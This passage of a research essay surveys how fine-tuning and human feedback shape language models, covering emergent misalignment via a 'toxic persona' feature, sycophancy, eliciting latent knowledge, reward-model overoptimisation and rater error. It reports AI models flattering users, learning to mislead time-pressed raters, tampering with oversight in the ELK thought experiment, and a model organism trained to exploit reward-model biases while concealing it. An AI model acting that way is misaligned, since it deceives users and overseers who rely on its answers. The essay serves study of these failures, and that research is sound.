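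The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on speech by morally questionable characters. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers like a comic villain's, so the feature already affected the model's behaviour before it saw the bad advice. Reducing it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, too few to cause any misaligned answers on the test.

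*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features originate in pretraining, but only an experiment that removed such stories could confirm it.

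Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning depends on a direction that already exists in the model's activations. He ran the same answers through Qwen2.5 14B Instruct twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in their activations came from the description. He repeated this for four unrelated subjects and found that the differences lay largely along the same few directions. Their overlap was 657 times what chance would produce.

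He then blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the same directions he had blocked to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is the strongest evidence here that narrow training works through something already in the model. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, perhaps because the narrow lesson depended on the general one, or because the block interfered with learning more widely. Nadaf used one model, which had already gone through post-training, so the experiment cannot show whether the directions came from pretraining.

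### Preference training and toxicity

Few of these experiments used comparisons, the usual form of human feedback. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines how training on comparisons changes GPT-2 medium internally. The researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not, and it classified new comments correctly 94% of the time. They then searched the model's weights for vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. When active, these vectors made the model more likely to produce insults and obscenities.

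Next, the researchers used DPO to train the model on machine-generated pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score from an automated detector fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Subtracting the probe's direction from the original model's activations lowered the score to 0.245.

Training on the comparisons hardly changed the toxic vectors. Almost every part of the network stayed nearly identical, but many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift that kept the toxic vectors from activating. The model still contained these vectors but had learned to avoid using them, which helps explain why Guan and colleagues could bring back harmful behaviour by training safety-trained models on ordinary instructions.

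The result is consistent with the selection reading, but two features of the design made it likely. The researchers used their probe to generate the toxic example in each pair, so the training examples differed along a direction they already knew the model had. DPO also penalises departures from the original model, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this kind of penalty is why the changes were so small and widely spread. A method without this penalty might have altered the toxic vectors themselves.

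### What a model learns about the feedback

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues studied how accurately four small models learned the preferences behind their feedback. In one task, a program rewarded three of the models for using positive words, based on a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. In others, the researchers used DPO on comparisons, either to make the models more helpful and harmless or to make them toxic.

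For the models trained on comparisons, probes distinguished text that matched the feedback from text that went against it at least 99.8% of the time. The word ratings were much harder to recover. The probes gave between 76% and 92% of words the correct sign, but their predictions barely tracked how positive or negative each word was, with a rank correlation of at most 0.09, where 1 is perfect.

One possible reason is that the models had learned which words were good or bad, but not how good or bad they were. The probes did better on words that the trained model used often, which suggests that finer distinctions need more feedback on each word. But the probes may also have been too simple to find what the models had learned.

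Luke Marks and colleagues probed the models only after feedback training, so their study cannot show whether the feedback taught the models something new or selected something they already had. Even before feedback, a model can probably tell pleasant text from nasty text. Running the same probes on the models before that training would have shown how much of the 99.8% was new.

### A maze with no moral content

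Training on insults and bad advice predictably affects a model's concept of badness, because both already have bad associations. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, tried to remove those associations. They trained several language models to move through a maze of emoji, where a program rewarded them for reaching a ruler, punished them for reaching a card index, and did neither for a receipt. Swapping the emoji gave the same results, so the findings did not depend on the models' existing associations with rulers.

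After training, the researchers separately averaged the activations for moves that led to reward and moves that led to punishment. The two directions were almost opposite. The punishment direction matched negative emotions and made words about failure and impossibility more likely. Steering a model along it led to gloomy self-descriptions, uncertainty, refusals and repeated changes of mind on unrelated tasks.

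The most informative test applied the same directions to models that had never seen the maze. Han reports in *How's it going?*, his summary of the study, that the directions had the same effects on these models, including those that had only been pretrained. The directions also distinguished right answers from wrong ones in maths and general knowledge. But when the researchers computed directions from an untrained model's moves in the maze, they found little structure. The models therefore already represented whether things were going well or badly, and training connected the ruler and the card index to that representation.

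Each reading fits part of this result. The model learned something new from the rewards, that rulers are good in this maze, partly by using its existing distinction between good and bad. Han notes that this distinction may be only one part of what reward changes.

A shared direction of this kind could help explain why feedback on one subject spreads to others, as when Canale's training against false answers also reduced risky dispositions. It would not specify whether the nurse should keep the secret. Two people with opposite views could each reward a model for agreeing with them, and the same general representation of success could support learning either view.

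### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Training on a single maths problem can raise a model's scores across several branches of maths, presumably by drawing out skills it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers ever does more than draw out existing skills.

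They used a measure called pass@k. A model attempts each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 99.4%. If reinforcement learning raises the chance to 60% on five of the problems and lowers it to zero on the others, pass@1 rises to 30% while pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve only half of the problems.

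Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, so they could already generate those solutions without the training.

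To check whether lucky guesses had inflated the base models' maths scores, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems each model had solved. The base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the coding results, because a program must pass a whole set of tests.

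Demonstrations from a stronger model had a different effect. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k tested. It learned from the solutions to reason in ways it had not managed by itself.

The experiment measures what a model can reach within a certain number of attempts, much as Li and Liu propose, so the result can depend on that number. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in two. The base model will usually fail 256 times in a row, which makes the ability seem new, but it will succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. The chance of success also affects how much feedback is needed. A model with a one in 50 chance needs about 50 marked attempts on average to produce its first correct answer, and a model with a one in 10,000 chance needs about 10,000.

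New abilities can also come from combining old ones. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 10% of the time, independently. It would solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts, so rewards on that problem alone would teach it nothing. On one-step problems, it would earn a reward about every ten attempts. If practice on those raised its success at each step to 90%, it would solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but no practical value of k would have been large enough to show it combining all ten.

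This is a reason to expect more from longer training that starts with easier problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can give a model abilities its base model lacks, though this is disputed. Reinforcement learning can create skills in other settings. For example, Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot learned backflips with no pretraining.

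Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods they tested. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight slightly improved the model's pass@k, but the base model still overtook it. They leave open whether much more training would reverse the result. They also suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might let models find solutions their base models could not reach.

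## When more labels of the same kind do not help

Random mistakes by raters increase the number of labels a developer needs, but they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, whereas mistakes that follow a pattern do not. *SIMIT* (2026) recounts that noise unrelated to the question leaves the best-fitting model unchanged even at substantial rates, while errors concentrated where a model already goes wrong reinforce its mistakes. Human errors often follow a pattern because raters share habits and beliefs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling errors as a structured result of human judgement, not just random noise.

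### A false belief that raters share

Suppose raters choose between a true and a false answer to each of many factual questions. On 5% of the questions, they share a mistaken belief that the false answer is true. They also accidentally choose the answer they don't believe in a random 10% of all comparisons. A model trained on their choices could learn either what raters believe or what is true. Choosing the answer raters believe matches 90% of the labels, while choosing the true answer matches 86%. The two are equally accurate on most questions, but the true answer usually doesn't match the label on questions where raters are mistaken.

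If pretraining has made truth much the simpler concept, so that it takes 3 bits to describe and the raters' beliefs take 20, truth starts with a lead of 17 bits, or about 131,000 times the weight. Labels on ordinary questions support both concepts equally. On a disputed question, a label for the false answer multiplies the odds of the belief concept over truth by nine, a gain of 3.2 bits. A label for the true answer, which raters give only by mistake, shifts the odds toward truth by the same amount. On average, the belief concept gains about 2.5 bits per disputed question.

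| Labels | Disputed questions among them | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Truth, by 17 bits |
| 100 | 5 | Truth, by 4 bits |
| 134 | About 7 | Neither |
| 200 | 10 | Raters' beliefs, by 8 bits |
| 1,000 | 50 | Raters' beliefs, by 110 bits |

A developer would probably get the truthful concept with 100 labels but almost certainly get the wrong one with 1,000. Testing the model on new labels from the same raters would hide the problem, because the wrong concept matches 90% of those labels and the truthful one matches 86%.

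Truth's initial advantage can offset rater errors on about seven disputed questions, and labeling more ordinary questions does not raise that number. Seven errors in a set of 10,000 labels is an error rate of 0.07%.

If the developer removed every disputed question, the two concepts would predict the remaining labels equally well, and truth's lead would stay at 17 bits however many labels were added. The learner would favor truth here because its description is shorter. If the raters' beliefs had the shorter description, the learner would favor them instead, and more labels of this kind could not change that. Canale's planted trigger is a real case of this problem, since examples without the trigger could not show whether a model had lost or kept the planted reply.

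### The latent-knowledge argument

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) apply this problem to AI systems that know more than their raters. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, could look fine on video. To predict that video accurately, the AI must somehow represent the swap or the tampering, so its developers train an extra component, called a reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening. They label the reporter's answers only for scenes simple enough that people know what happened.

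Two reporters would fit those labels.

- **The direct translator** finds what the AI represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters give the same answers about every scene that people understand, and differ only when the tampering would fool a person. If the labels contain shared mistakes, the human simulator fits them better. If they contain none, both reporters fit the labels equally well, and training produces whichever one is easier to find.

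Better-informed raters help, but after each improvement a reporter could still fit the labels by simulating a more capable observer. Having the person who planned the tampering label it would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an exceptionally careful viewer. Raters with AI assistants could catch tampering that no unaided person would notice, but a reporter could simulate those assisted raters too.

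Christiano and colleagues therefore look for ways to favour the direct translator even when both it and the human simulator fit the labels. A penalty on complexity could do this if the translator's rules for each concept are simpler than the simulator's whole model of human reasoning. This may stop working as the AI grows, because the translation rules may get longer while the human model stays the same size. For instance, an AI that tracked individual atoms would need a long rule to determine whether they formed a diamond.

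Another approach is to penalise a reporter for using late steps in the AI's calculation, because the AI calculates what happens to the diamond before it calculates the video. This can fail if a thief rigs the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, and answer accordingly, before the AI has calculated whether it is.

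In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, paid out $274,000, and had a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible AI on which it would fail, however unlikely that AI is. Their argument therefore shows that labels from people cannot guarantee a truthful reporter, but not that training would usually produce an untruthful one. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

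### Whether truth is the simpler concept

Labels can produce a truthful model only if the model already represents what is true separately from what people would say. Telling the truth must also be easier for the model to learn than saying what people would say, by enough to outweigh any mistakes the raters share.

The natural abstraction view, associated with John Wentworth, gives some reason for optimism. On this view, the world can be summarised efficiently in only a limited number of ways, so very different learners will arrive at many of the same concepts. "Diamond" would then have a short translation even in a very capable AI. Liu and colleagues' finding that different base models group values in similar ways fits this view, but those models learned from similar human text, so they might have agreed even if the view is wrong. Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that language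 models use mostly human concepts, but also that some of their thinking is alien and will become more so.

Even if the view is right, it may not favour the truth, because "what people believe" is also a natural concept. Pretraining constantly trains language models to model it, by rewarding them for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could reuse the AI's existing model of people, which would make the human simulator easy to learn. Canale found flattery in large base models, which suggests that they can already work out what a particular person would say.

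Whether a model copies its raters' mistakes can depend on what kind of mistakes they are. Harris, Corra and colleagues note in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first, so a model with a strong concept of the right answer may ignore errors in its feedback. They cite a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels made fewer mistakes than the weaker model. Familiarising the strong model with the task beforehand, without labels, helped it recover more correct answers. But the strong models still copied some of the weaker model's errors. Harris and colleagues expect models to copy errors when a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, accounts for many of them.

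The result in the worked example depends on the raters' 50 mistakes following a pattern. If the mistakes had nothing in common, a model could reproduce them only by memorising each one. Picking out one question among 1,000 takes about ten bits, and matching the rater's wrong label on it saves about three, so the true answers would still give the shorter description. The shared belief gives a shorter one because a single 20-bit concept predicts all 50 mistakes.

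### Agreement with the user

Users are often right, so "agree with the user" and "give the true answer" fit many of the same labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowd workers. They had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, then used those descriptions to predict which reply the worker chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. The workers also tended to reward truthfulness, and no single feature changed the probability that a worker chose a reply by more than about six percentage points.

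"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model had been trained on human comparisons for helpfulness and AI comparisons for harmlessness. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers choosing between explained corrections and agreeing replies also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

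Adding raters can make labels worse when each rater is wrong more often than right. If five raters each independently pick the correct label 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time. The majority would be right 84% of the time if each rater were right 70% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues made the reward model favour flattering replies less without any new labels, by placing a user's request for truthful answers before each conversation. The model must already have been able to distinguish truthful replies from flattering ones to some extent, so this is evidence for selection. Even with the added request, it still fell well short of a perfect judge.

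More recent work suggests that human labels favour flattery less than this implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much replies agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

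| Human comparisons | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' crowd workers | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that people generally reward flattery. They add that comparisons where the user is right can still teach a model to associate agreement with reward, because they don't separate a preference for agreement from a preference for accuracy.

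The bottom two rows differ by nearly 26 points on wrong moral claims, so who the raters are and what they judge can matter a great deal. Flattery can also come from the prompt. Across 14 models, putting a description of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by seven points, without any further training.

### Wrong answers that convince hurried raters

Training against raters' judgements could also teach a model to exploit what raters fail to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two seven-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and was trained against reward models based on human judgements. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because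 a pilot study had shown that people mostly tried a few simple cases. Raters had ten minutes to judge each program.

Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted about 24 points more of the answers in reading and 18 points more in programming. The reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

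These results are in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. Raters who can't check an answer still give a model some incentive to be convincing instead of correct, but Wen and colleagues' figures don't reliably show how often ordinary training has that effect.

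### Features that go together

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats these cases as a problem of cause and effect. If two features of an answer always appear together, comparisons cannot show which one the raters wanted, and if they nearly always do, telling them apart takes a great many comparisons.

Length is the best-known example. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which training against a reward model built on Stack Exchange votes made answers longer and worse. But voters sometimes prefer the shorter answer, so extra labels can slowly separate length from quality. This happened in Wang and colleagues' run on 15 million votes.

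Collecting more labels in the same way would not fix a confusion caused by who supplies them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask specialised questions and like detailed answers full of jargon. If people only judge answers to their own questions, a reward model may learn that specialised questions call for jargon, when the experts simply prefer it. A patient who asked the same question might want plain language. Having patients judge answers to the experts' questions would show whether the preference for jargon depends on the question or the person.

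### When reward models stop helping

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared three sources of reward at ByteDance. On tasks that programs could check, test scores rose throughout training. When the reward model could compare an answer with a known correct one, scores rose until about step 2,800. When it had no correct answer for comparison, scores rose until about step 2,100 and then fell, much as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen with synthetic labels.

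The team also added five million prompts to its original one million, and performance did not improve. The reward model scored about 90% of the answers to the new prompts above the reference answers, but when the researchers read them, many were worse and contained features that artificially raised their scores. Keeping only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts improved the results. Keeping 20% or 50% worked less well.

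The experiment added prompts, not human labels, so it doesn't show that more labels would have been useless. The rewards also covered different tasks, and the reward model had correct answers for maths and logic but not for creative writing, so the 700-step gap may partly reflect the difference in subject. Still, the results fit the idea that extra training on a flawed reward mainly teaches a model the flaws in that reward.

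### Labels that tell the concepts apart

In the worked example, 1,000 ordinary labels favour the raters' false beliefs over the truth by 110 bits. Adding about 44 labels on disputed questions, from people who knew the right answers but made slips at the same rate, would make the combined evidence favour the truth. If those people labelled questions at random, they would need to label nearly 900 to reach that many disputed ones, so most of the saving in labels comes from knowing which questions are disputed.

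Christiano and colleagues suggest finding the training examples that most influence a model's answers in situations where the two reporters would disagree, and relabelling or discarding them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately changing the answers that people compare. For example, to separate length from quality, a developer could ask raters to compare two versions of an answer that differ in length but not content.

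Correcting existing labels can work better than adding more. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies systems that decide which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Standard systems had stayed at 79 to 83% accuracy for a decade. The researchers used a leading language model to relabel the training text. When they retrained three of these systems on the new labels and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by several points.

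Debate can also help raters with hard cases. One model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a judge decides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate improved the labels on code and logic problems only when the critic recognised correct answers better than the judge did alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Human judges may be biased, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) warns that models could learn to exploit those biases instead of defending correct answers.

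Harris and colleagues told a model how good its feedback was. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to judge whether a user's one-digit sums were correct, using an automatic reward that often favoured agreement. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the prompt later described an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to improve. One-digit sums are also far easier to check than most answers that fool people.

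Developers can also test which concept a model has learned, for example by reversing the user's stated opinion to check for flattery. For subtler cases, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a model trained to exploit known biases in reward models while concealing that it does so (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Because researchers know what this model conceals, they can measure whether their methods find it. A method that finds a planted fault may still miss one that arises by accident. A probe that had detected a planted fault almost perfectly did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues used it on their own models' misleading answers, though the bugs in those models' training make that failure hard to interpret.

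These remedies are hardest to apply to moral judgement. Christiano and colleagues limit their argument to plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, where a better-informed person could in principle correct the label. Nobody has a verified answer to the nurse's dilemma. A developer could still ask raters for a quick verdict, then ask again after they have heard the daughter's side and had time to think. The cases where they change their minds would help distinguish what sounds right to a hurried rater from what that rater would endorse on reflection.
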